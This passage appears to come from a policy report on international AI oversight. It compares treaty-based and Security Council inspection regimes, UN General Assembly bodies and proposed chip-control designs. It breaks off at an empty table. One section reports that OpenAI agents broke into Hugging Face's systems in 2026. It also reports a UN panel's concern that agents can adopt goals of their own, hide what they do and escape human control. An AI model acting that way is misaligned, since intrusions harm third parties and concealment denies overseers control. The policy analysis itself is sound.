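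No challenge inspection has taken place so far, so this power is untested in the cases where it would matter most. An AI treaty would probably face pressure for similar exemptions, and a president could use one to keep inspectors away from almost any frontier model with military uses. Negotiators should at least try to require a government that refuses inspection to offer other evidence, such as test results from a machine both sides trust.

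The most intrusive access came from treaties between the two nuclear superpowers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and they carried out 328 in all. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to protect their design.

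Each government accepted these visits because its own inspectors had the same rights in the other country. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that the exchange had become unequal because Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

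China has never had such a treaty with the United States, but it has some experience with reciprocal inspection. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to limit troops near their shared borders and to let each side check the other's numbers.

Counting chips would be the closest AI equivalent to counting warheads. The United States and China could each declare their large data centres and let the other's inspectors visit a few every year, without showing them any model weights. Inspectors could confirm how many chips a site holds, but not what the chips are training. Even this would be harder to agree than New START, because the American and Russian nuclear arsenals were roughly equal, while Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". An American government that believes this may see little to gain from showing China its data centres. China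 might fear that the United States would learn from a count which chip restrictions were working.

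## Whether states comply more with rules they accepted

Inspectors usually find it easier to work in a state that has agreed to let them in. But governments tend to accept rules they expect to find easy to follow, so their compliance does not prove that consent makes them obey. If this selection explains much of the good record of treaties, having the Security Council impose an AI inspectorate would reduce compliance less than that record suggests.

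### Why a rule attracts compliance

The international lawyer Thomas Franck began with a puzzle in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988). Most states follow international rules much of the time, sometimes against their short-term interests, although there is very little force behind the rules. Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, explains this by legitimacy. A rule is legitimate, in his sense, if people believe that its makers and enforcers followed "right process", meaning the procedures that the community of states accepts. Such a rule has *compliance pull*, a tendency to attract obedience without force. Four properties strengthen it:

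- Determinacy means that the text makes clear what it requires. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, partly over the mining of its harbours, American lawyers could have invoked a reservation that let their government declare the matter "domestic". They did not, and Franck thinks the word's meaning was too clear for them to try.
- Symbolic validation means that rituals, emblems or long usage mark the rule as part of the established order. Franck credits the blue helmets of UN peacekeepers with restraining armies that could easily defeat them.
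- Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike, and that any exceptions follow a general principle. Trade preferences for the poorest countries pass this test. Debt relief for countries whose names begin with A to M would fail it.
- Adherence means that the rule comes from the community's accepted procedures for making rules. Council resolutions usually open by citing the Charter and earlier resolutions to show this.

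In Franck's theory, consent strengthens a rule's compliance pull, but a rule can have that pull without consent. Franck argues that states owe some duties because they belong to the international community, including the duty to keep their treaties. A Council order to admit AI inspectors would have what he calls adherence, because the Council would be acting under the Charter, which every UN member accepted. The order would be weak on coherence if the Council inspected only states without a veto.

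Even a treaty that every party has ratified can put little pressure on states to comply if its terms are vague. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf let coastal states claim the seabed out to whatever depth they could exploit, so the limit moved as drilling improved. An AI treaty that covered "frontier models" without defining them would have the same fault.

Franck's theory is hard to test because a government that obeys a rule out of self-interest will also say it respects the rule. He draws on a study of why individual Americans obey the law, and governments may not behave like individuals.

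### Breaches that nobody planned

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states are generally inclined to keep their treaties. They do not claim to have proved this, since nobody could count every time a state complied. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

They give practical reasons for the assumption. Officials save time by following an existing rule instead of weighing the pros and cons again. Governments also adapt a treaty to their interests over years of negotiation. And breaking a promise does more damage than doing the same thing without having made one. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would have built something in response, but building it in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would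 also have damaged cooperation on everything else.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most treaty breaches to unclear wording, a government's lack of capacity, or social and economic changes it cannot control. They therefore favour settling disputes about meaning, giving technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct easier for others to see. They doubt that sanctions do much good, because sanctions are costly to organize and work mainly against weak states.

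The argument that states break rules because the rules are unclear or they lack the capacity to comply fits many of the failures under Resolution 1540, where some governments lacked the staff to draft export controls. It fits Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM badly, because Iraq understood what the Council wanted and had enough officials to hide the evidence.

### High compliance with easy rules

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but they deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to write, so they can comply without much enforcement if they choose treaties that require little of them.

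They argue that what matters is a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements would need stronger penalties even if the figures were different.

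Some arms treaties suggest that states comply when a treaty requires little change and cheat when it requires more. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze American land-based missile launchers at a number the United States had no plans to exceed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more of its parties, and they cheated in ways that unclear wording cannot explain. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%.

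Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles but had no formal penalties. They suggest that such agreements may look deeper than they were, since the Soviet political system was changing. This explanation is more convincing for the treaties of the early 1990s than for one signed in 1987. But the treaty did have an informal penalty, since either side could have answered a breach by building missiles again.

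In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein tested the selection problem on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Earlier work by Beth Simmons had found that states that accepted this duty imposed fewer restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical method that also allowed for unobserved differences between states that accepted it and states that did not. She found that the legal commitment then had little effect of its own, because most of the states that accepted it had already intended to avoid such restrictions.

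Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year using a different method. They compared states that were similar before they committed, and still found an effect. The dispute concerns one monetary rule, so we cannot use it to estimate how much an AI treaty would change behaviour, but it does show that counting compliant members is a poor way to measure a treaty's effect.

Companies would easily comply with an AI treaty that only required them to publish safety tests they already publish. A limit on training runs would demand much more, because a company might have to give up a model it expected to earn billions from. Even if every company complied, the limit could still be inadequate. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population still collapsed because the quotas were too high.

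### The charge that five states exempt themselves

Through the Council, the five permanent members can impose duties on other states and veto the same duties for themselves. In Franck's terms, this is a failure of coherence unless the five can justify the exception with a principle that other states also accept.

Security Council Resolution 687 described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but the Council never ordered comparable steps from Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons. Iraq's complaint about this was self-serving, but other Arab governments shared it.

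A treaty can contain the same inequality. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates IAEA safeguards as adequate on legitimacy, because states accepted them in return for civilian nuclear technology, but strained on domination, because the five permanent members keep nuclear weapons that others may not acquire. These are one author's ratings, but they fit the history, since states without nuclear weapons agreed to an unequal bargain and have complained about it ever since. An AI treaty could avoid the inequality, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, if the United States and China accepted equal duties.

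Sellström describes distrust outside the West that includes a charge of double standards. In his account, Western intelligence services working with UNSCOM lost their objectivity because their governments wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and they kept supplying claims that Iraq was cheating. He finds the same distrust of the OPCW, whose members all consented to its rules, so consent to the treaty was not enough to make people trust the staff or their sources.

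### Kadi and the courts

Judges can also resist an imposed rule. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi as an associate of al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi had no chance to see the evidence or respond to it.

On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and the Al Barakaat foundation. It held that the EU had violated their rights to be heard and to have a court review the decision, and had restricted Kadi's right to property without justification. The judges said they were reviewing an EU law, not the Security Council's resolution. The ruling could still have left EU governments with a duty under the UN Charter that EU law stopped them from carrying out.

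The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. EU courts rejected the new listing too, and the final ruling came in July 2013. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012. Partly because of cases like his, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal.

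A company in the EU could bring a similar case against a law that made it admit Council inspectors. Its claim would be weaker than Kadi's, since an inspection takes much less from a company than a freeze on all its assets, though the claim would be stronger if inspectors could copy its model weights and no judge could hear its objections. An AI treaty would raise the same problem, because the court's reasoning also covered duties that the EU accepts by international agreement. Whoever founds the inspectorate should give companies a way to challenge what inspectors take, preferably one that does not delay entry.

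### What consent achieved with chemical weapons

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a sarin rocket, at a depot in Kentucky. The OPCW then confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. This is the largest arsenal of weapons of mass destruction whose elimination an inspectorate has verified.

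The convention set an original deadline of April 2007 and allowed extensions only to April 2012, but Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Technical problems and local opposition to burning nerve agent caused much of the American delay, so it looks like the kind of breach that Chayes and Chayes describe. Other members responded mainly by requiring progress reports and visits.

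Downs and colleagues would ask what would have happened without the convention. The US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the United States signed. But the same law allowed new weapons to replace them, and the United States later gave those up. The convention therefore changed American policy, but by less than the tonnage destroyed suggests.

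The Chemical Weapons Convention worked very well for the weapons that governments declared, but some members cheated. Syria kept undeclared weapons and used chemicals in attacks after joining. Libya joined in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities revealed shells filled with mustard agent he had never declared. The United Kingdom accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies.

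### Why the success rates cannot be compared

Treaties could have much higher compliance rates than Council inspection regimes simply because they cover different states. The Council has imposed inspections on states that had already fought wars or hidden weapons, while most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention never had a chemical arsenal. Suppose that willing states comply 95% of the time and resistant states 30% of the time, whether the Council or a treaty created the inspectorate. A treaty with 95 willing members and five resistant ones would have a compliance rate of about 92%, while a Council regime used only on resistant states would have a rate of 30%.

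Comparing how the same state responded to rules it accepted and rules the Security Council imposed removes part of the problem. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, secretly broke it, and ended its nuclear programme only after the Council imposed inspections. But by then it had also lost a war and was under an embargo. North Korea broke its treaty duties and then also disobeyed the Council's orders.

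It is also hard to tell which rules a state accepted freely. Chayes and Chayes point out that the Council insisted that Iraq formally accept Resolution 687, even though Iraq had already been defeated. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention while the United States was threatening air strikes. The evidence therefore cannot show how a government bound by a treaty would have behaved under a Council mandate, or the reverse.

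### States with little AI industry, and companies

A state with no large data centres gives up almost nothing by accepting limits on frontier training, so its compliance would be little evidence that the limits worked. Its cooperation would matter more if a developer wanted to move there to avoid inspection. The government would then have a new source of investment to protect and perhaps few officials able to regulate it. Help with licensing and technical staff would address the shortage of officials. Countering the incentive to protect the investment would require some benefit that the state could lose, such as access to chips.

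These states would also want a say in the rules. In a treaty negotiation they can form coalitions, as landlocked states did over the law of the sea and small islands did over climate change, but most of them have no vote in the Security Council at any given time. An AI body could improve its standing with them by hiring and training inspectors from their countries, and by basing duties on the amount of compute at a site. Unlike a list of exempt governments, a compute threshold would exempt most small states for a reason that applied equally to the United States and China.

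Companies do not join treaties or vote on resolutions, so a government's consent does not guarantee that its companies will consent. Their main concerns would probably be whether rivals face the same inspections and whether inspectors can keep secrets. An American developer has little reason to cooperate willingly if a Chinese competitor can refuse, and vice versa. Clear rules would also help, since a company can argue for months over what counts as a single training run.

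AI companies have voluntarily accepted some rules through their safety policies and pledges to governments. Rost rates these commitments as failing four of his six tests, including accountability, because the companies write the rules, judge their own compliance and can change the terms. He notes that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025. An inspectorate would need the power to hold companies to their commitments even after those commitments became burdensome.

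## Bodies founded by the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council

Governments that cannot get a resolution through the Security Council or agree on a treaty can turn to the UN General Assembly. Each of the 193 member states has one vote there and none has a veto, so a majority can set up a body over the objections of the United States, China or Russia. The Assembly did this in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI. However, bodies created this way cannot enter a country without an invitation.

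### What a majority can decide

Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations about it. Article 11 extends this to peace and security but requires the Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question that needs "action". In 1962 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) read "action" as coercive action, which left the Assembly free to send peacekeepers to a state that agreed to receive them.

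Article 12 of the UN Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it. But the two have long worked on the same crises at the same time, and the ICJ accepted this practice in 2004. Article 22 lets the Assembly create any subsidiary organs it thinks it needs. Assembly decisions on important questions require two thirds of the members present and voting, and decisions on other questions require a simple majority.

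The General Assembly can bind its members on the UN's internal business, above all the budget, so a state that is outvoted on the budget still owes its share. Almost everything else the Assembly adopts is a recommendation.

Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, if a veto stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend, but not require, collective measures. These can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council had authorized force in Korea that summer only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet delegate returned and blocked further decisions, the United States and its allies turned to the Assembly. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session, because the vote is procedural and cannot be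 vetoed. The Council called one over Ukraine in February 2022, two days after Russia's veto.

The 1950 resolution also set up an early kind of inspectorate, the Peace Observation Commission. Its fourteen member states could send observers to any area of international tension, but only with the consent of the state they would enter. The Assembly used the commission once, on Greece's northern border. The peacekeeping force the Assembly sent to Egypt in 1956 also depended on consent, and it left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew that consent.

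### Evidence on Syria, collected from outside

In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Council resolution that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016 the Assembly adopted Resolution 71/248, which Liechtenstein had drafted, by 105 votes to 15 with 52 abstentions. The resolution created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to collect, preserve and analyse evidence of the most serious crimes in Syria since March 2011. The mechanism also prepares files for prosecutors in courts with jurisdiction, but it cannot charge or try anyone.

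Russia called the resolution unlawful in a letter to the Secretary-General in February 2017. It argued that the Assembly had no prosecutorial powers and so could not give any to a new body. It also said that the Council was already dealing with Syria, so Article 12 of the UN Charter applied, and that Syria had never asked for this kind of legal help.

Supporters replied that the mechanism gives no orders and receives what people and governments choose to give it, and that the Assembly can ask for information under its general powers. They also cited the ICJ's acceptance of parallel work by the Council and the Assembly. The reply is convincing on collecting evidence but less so on preparing case files, which is part of a prosecutor's job. Each national prosecutor still decides what to do with a file, however. No international court has ruled on the dispute.

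The Syrian government did not let the mechanism into the country, but much of the evidence was already abroad. Syrian groups had smuggled out government documents, a military photographer had defected with tens of thousands of images, and the hundreds of thousands of Syrian refugees in Europe included witnesses and a few suspects. In April 2018 the mechanism agreed with 28 Syrian organizations on how to work together. It also collected material from governments and other UN investigations, and recorded where each item came from so a court could rely on it.

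National prosecutors have since sent the mechanism several hundred requests. It supported the French investigation that led to a trial in Paris in May 2024, where judges convicted three senior Syrian officials in their absence over the deaths of a French-Syrian father and son. The mechanism's head, Robert Petit, first visited Damascus in December 2024, two weeks after Assad fell.

A body like this is useful because other authorities have the power to compel. French police could search a flat in Paris and French judges could issue arrest warrants, and the mechanism gave them evidence they would have struggled to assemble alone. An AI evidence body could work with national regulators and courts in the same way.

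### Myanmar and the evidence held by Facebook

The UN Human Rights Council, which reports to the Assembly, also decides by majority. The Assembly elects its 47 member states. In September 2018 the Council voted 35 to three, with seven abstentions, to create a similar mechanism for Myanmar. China voted against it. The mechanism began work in August 2019 and covers crimes since 2011, including the army's violence against the Rohingya minority.

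Myanmar has never admitted the investigators. Bangladesh, where most of the Rohingya refugees live, has let them interview witnesses there. The mechanism has shared evidence with the International Criminal Court, with the parties to The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar at the ICJ, and with prosecutors in Argentina.

Facebook, an important source for the mechanism, had removed accounts linked to Myanmar's army in 2018 and kept the data. In August 2020 the mechanism's head, Nicholas Koumjian, complained publicly that the company had not handed over relevant evidence. Facebook supplied a first set of data later that month, and the mechanism eventually used Facebook's material to trace how the army had covertly spread hate speech. Public criticism may have helped, but Facebook still chose what to release and when. It was also being asked for evidence about a foreign army, whereas an AI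 developer would be handing over evidence about itself.

### Ghouta and the value of being nearby

In 1987 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate member states' reports of chemical, biological or toxin weapons use, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement the next year. The Secretary-General's mechanism has no standing team, as Sellström has complained. It uses lists of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. A member state can request an investigation without a vote, but the experts need permission to enter the country concerned.

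In March 2013 Syria asked for an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and the United Kingdom asked the Secretary-General to investigate other alleged attacks as well. Syria objected to the wider inquiry, and the dispute over terms kept Sellström's team out of the country until 18 August.

Three days after the team arrived in Damascus, rockets hit Ghouta, a few kilometres away. Syria agreed to a visit on 25 August, under heavy international pressure, and inspectors went in the next day. A sniper hit one of their cars. They examined rocket remains, took soil and blood samples and interviewed survivors, and by 16 September they had reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. They had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets, but they published the directions from which two had come, and outside analysts argued over what those directions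 implied.

The team never got to Khan al-Assal. It found credible information that chemical weapons had been used there, but it could not independently verify the attack without samples it had collected itself. The same experts reached a much firmer conclusion where they arrived within days of an attack. Server logs can disappear faster than traces of sarin, so investigators of an AI incident would need terms of access agreed in advance.

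### How opponents can still squeeze these bodies

The Assembly first funded the Syria mechanism through donations, then moved it to the UN's regular budget from 2020 over Russia's objections. Even regular-budget funding is insecure, because several large contributors, above all the United States, have paid late or not in full, and the UN has cut spending across its programmes. In 2025 the Myanmar mechanism could use only about three quarters of its approved budget. It expected to lose around a fifth of its regular-budget staff in 2026, and grants that paid for witness protection were running out.

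The United States and China must each pay at least a fifth of the UN's regular budget. A new AI body would therefore depend heavily on the two governments it most needed to scrutinize, unless it found other donors.

Governments can also pressure individuals. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the Human Rights Council's expert on the Palestinian territories.

### The scientific panel on AI

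In 2024 the Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. On 26 August 2025 it created two bodies, again without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union welcomed the consensus as proof that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, said it had been flexible in the talks but still demanded help with skills and infrastructure.

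The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the mandates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They write one summary report a year "synthesizing and analysing existing research", plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The reports are meant to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

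The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and other groups for up to two days a year. Its two co-chairs write a summary, but it cannot adopt binding rules. The Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are both limited to non-military uses of AI. The UN General Assembly gave neither body the right to enter premises, demand documents or question anyone.

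The consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the expert Russia had nominated. In the Security Council, the United States could have vetoed the appointments. The Panel started work with two American and two Chinese members, the most its rules allow from any one country.

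The Panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic". Most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. According to the United Nations, the Panel presented these findings at the Dialogue's first full meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The next Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

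### What the Panel could find out about an incident

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The Panel concluded that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident was "no assurance" that people would keep control of more capable systems. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

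The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based its facts on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research, according to the web summary of its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel made no recommendations, though some news reports presented its review of practices in aviation and nuclear power as a list of demands. It published within weeks of METR's report, but it could not have checked whether OpenAI had left anything out.

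In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about the model. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that holding companies liable for harm would be a better remedy than a technical fix. This is partly unfair, since the Panel did criticize the cybersecurity and discuss liability. But the objection has some force because the Panel has no investigative powers. The companies decided what to disclose, and that probably influenced which questions the Panel could answer. A court hearing a liability claim could order OpenAI to produce its internal records.

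Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has not shown how its independence is secured. As safeguards, members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. In February the United Kingdom urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement, which would help outsiders judge the Panel's independence. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for developing countries, adds that scientific panels lose authority if they neglect either scientific freedom or political support.

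### Which oversight tasks need more than a majority

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to UN figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. António Guterres used the Panel's brief to call for a new international body to set AI standards, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. The table shows how much of each main task a body created by majority vote could do.

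| Task | Possible by majority vote alone | Needs consent or compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Records that victims, researchers and other governments hand over | The developer's own logs |
| Assessing models | Tests of downloadable models, and of others through public access | Unreleased models, or versions without safeguards |
| Hearing whistleblowers | Confidential interviews, remotely or in a willing country | Protection from lawsuits and prosecution at home |
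| Setting standards | Recommended safety tests and formats for incident reports | A legal duty to use them |
| Counting chips | Estimates from satellite images, power use and sales records | A count inside the building |
| Checking a training run | Almost nothing | Entry, logs, code and weights |

Evidence of an AI intrusion often exists in at least two places. If an agent breaks into a company abroad, that company has its own records, and its government can let investigators examine them even if the developer's government objects. An Assembly mechanism could compare incidents across countries and preserve such records for national authorities to use. American state attorneys general have legal powers that no UN body has, and The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that fifteen of them demanded that evidence of the Hugging Face incident be preserved.

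Testing published models is easier still. Anyone can download the leading Chinese open-weight models, so a UN laboratory could study them without asking China. It would learn less about American models available only through a company's website, where the company controls the version and can close the laboratory's account. Neither kind of test would have revealed the Hugging Face problem in time, because it arose during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations. Testing only easily accessible models would also scrutinize the more open developers more closely, which could discourage them from releasing weights.

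A whistleblower could tell investigators about an undeclared training run, and UN immunities would help keep the interview records confidential. Those immunities would not stop an employer from suing over a broken confidentiality agreement, or a government from prosecuting someone for revealing classified work. The Myanmar mechanism has had trouble funding witness protection, so the body should not invite people to take these risks until it has secure funding to protect them.

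The Assembly is best suited to setting standards, because its recommendations can influence national law and later treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began in 1948 as a non-binding Assembly resolution. But a recommendation has this influence only if states want the rule. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain that some governments favour the Assembly as a forum on autonomous weapons because it includes every member state and does not need consensus. Most states still prefer the smaller treaty forum in Geneva, which works by consensus and includes the military powers.

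In a speech to the Human Rights Council in September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He wanted independent verification to replace companies' own reports, according to The Next Web. The Human Rights Council could create a body to document breaches of such red lines, but it could not oblige a state to accept the red lines or the inspectors.

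The Panel could not take on most of these tasks under its present mandate, which covers existing research. The Assembly can reconsider that mandate during its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel and Dialogue. A majority could then add a testing laboratory or an evidence archive. The Assembly would also have to find funding, because it told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and Dialogue from existing resources and left them to rely on donations for the rest. The Panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

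## Combining the two foundations for AI oversight

A General Assembly body cannot make anyone open a data centre to inspectors, and the Security Council and treaty agencies can each do so only in some states. The founders of an AI oversight body could combine the powers of the Council and the agencies, or replace part of those powers with control over the supply of AI chips.

Four designs cover the main options. The terms for a coalition that controls chips come from a full draft treaty. The terms for a standing Council inspectorate come from a proposal for weapons by Rolf Ekéus, the former head of UNSCOM. The terms for the other two are inferences from how states have dealt with nuclear and chemical weapons.

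### An agency that the Council extends to outsiders

States would found the *extended agency* by a treaty that would enter into force only once the United States and China had both ratified it. Its inspectors could enter data centres in every member state on equal terms. Later, the Council would order all other states to license large data centres, as in a 1540-type resolution, and, for the first time, to admit inspectors.

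The treaty would bind its members by their own consent, and the Security Council would use its powers under the UN Charter to extend the obligations to other states. Any permanent member could veto that extension, and the agency could lose most of its purpose if the United States or China withdrew.

Belfield doubts that China would be a member, citing general antagonism, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely. China would then have little reason to let the Council impose that agency's rules on others, so this design probably needs both the US and China as members from the start.

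### A standing Council inspectorate

In his SIPRI essay, Ekéus proposes a permanent subsidiary body of the UN Security Council to verify that states have no secret weapons programmes. It would concentrate on weapons and their production and leave routine checks on nuclear material to the IAEA. Analysts at headquarters would study trade patterns and information from governments, and a reserve of regularly trained inspectors would be ready to leave at short notice. The body would act on the Council's decisions, but it could also warn the Council of a possible threat.

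An AI version, the *standing inspectorate*, could track chip sales, power use and incident reports. The Council would create it with one resolution, but its inspectors could enter a country only after another resolution named that country. A permanent member could therefore veto any mission. The power to give warnings would make a veto a little harder, because the member would be blocking an inspection that the Council's own analysts had recommended.

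Findlay suggests that a Security Council inspection body could hire inspectors from the treaty agencies, even for work in states outside their treaties. The body would still need a rule to enforce, and until states agreed on a general limit for AI, the Council would have to write a limit into each resolution, as it did with Iraq's missiles.

### A pact that the Council endorses

The United States and China could instead negotiate an *endorsed pact* and take it to the Council, as the United States and Russia did with their plan for Syria's chemical weapons. Each government's inspectors would visit the other's data centres. Either government could end the arrangement by leaving.

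*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two countries might work up to this. They would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the early steps.

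The endorsement would bind other states only if the Council "decided" that they must follow certain terms. The permanent members have had little practice agreeing on such language for AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three Council meetings on the subject up to April 2025, and none involved a vote.

### A coalition that controls the chips

The stages above lead to a full draft treaty, which Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization, published in November 2025. They intend it to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

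Any state could join this *chip coalition*, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and they could add other states to it. The Council would fund a technical body, appoint its head, and amend the treaty for all members. Coalition members outside the Council could only recommend amendments.

The draft would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which several governments have applied extra scrutiny. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Members would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient, because it would undermine the limits.

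To make checking possible, members would have 120 days to move almost all their AI chips into declared facilities. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. A member suspected of hiding a site would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council had approved the inspection.

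Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, as a last resort.

The draft treaty's clause on the use of force has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. The clause relies on pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments reject, and the treaty's members cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined.

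A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or send them abroad, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's facilities through an agreement that also includes the United States.

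*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes controlling chips to prevent dangerous training. It would combine export controls and production quotas with limits built into the hardware, though it says some of the hardware is not ready.

### Three test cases

The table applies each design to three cases: a small state outside every AI agreement hides a data centre, a company in a permanent member secretly exceeds a training limit, and the United States or China withdraws. Plain text shows what each design's rules or the Charter would allow, and italics mark inferences about what would happen.

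| Design | Hidden data centre in a small non-member | Breach by a company in a permanent member | Leading member withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
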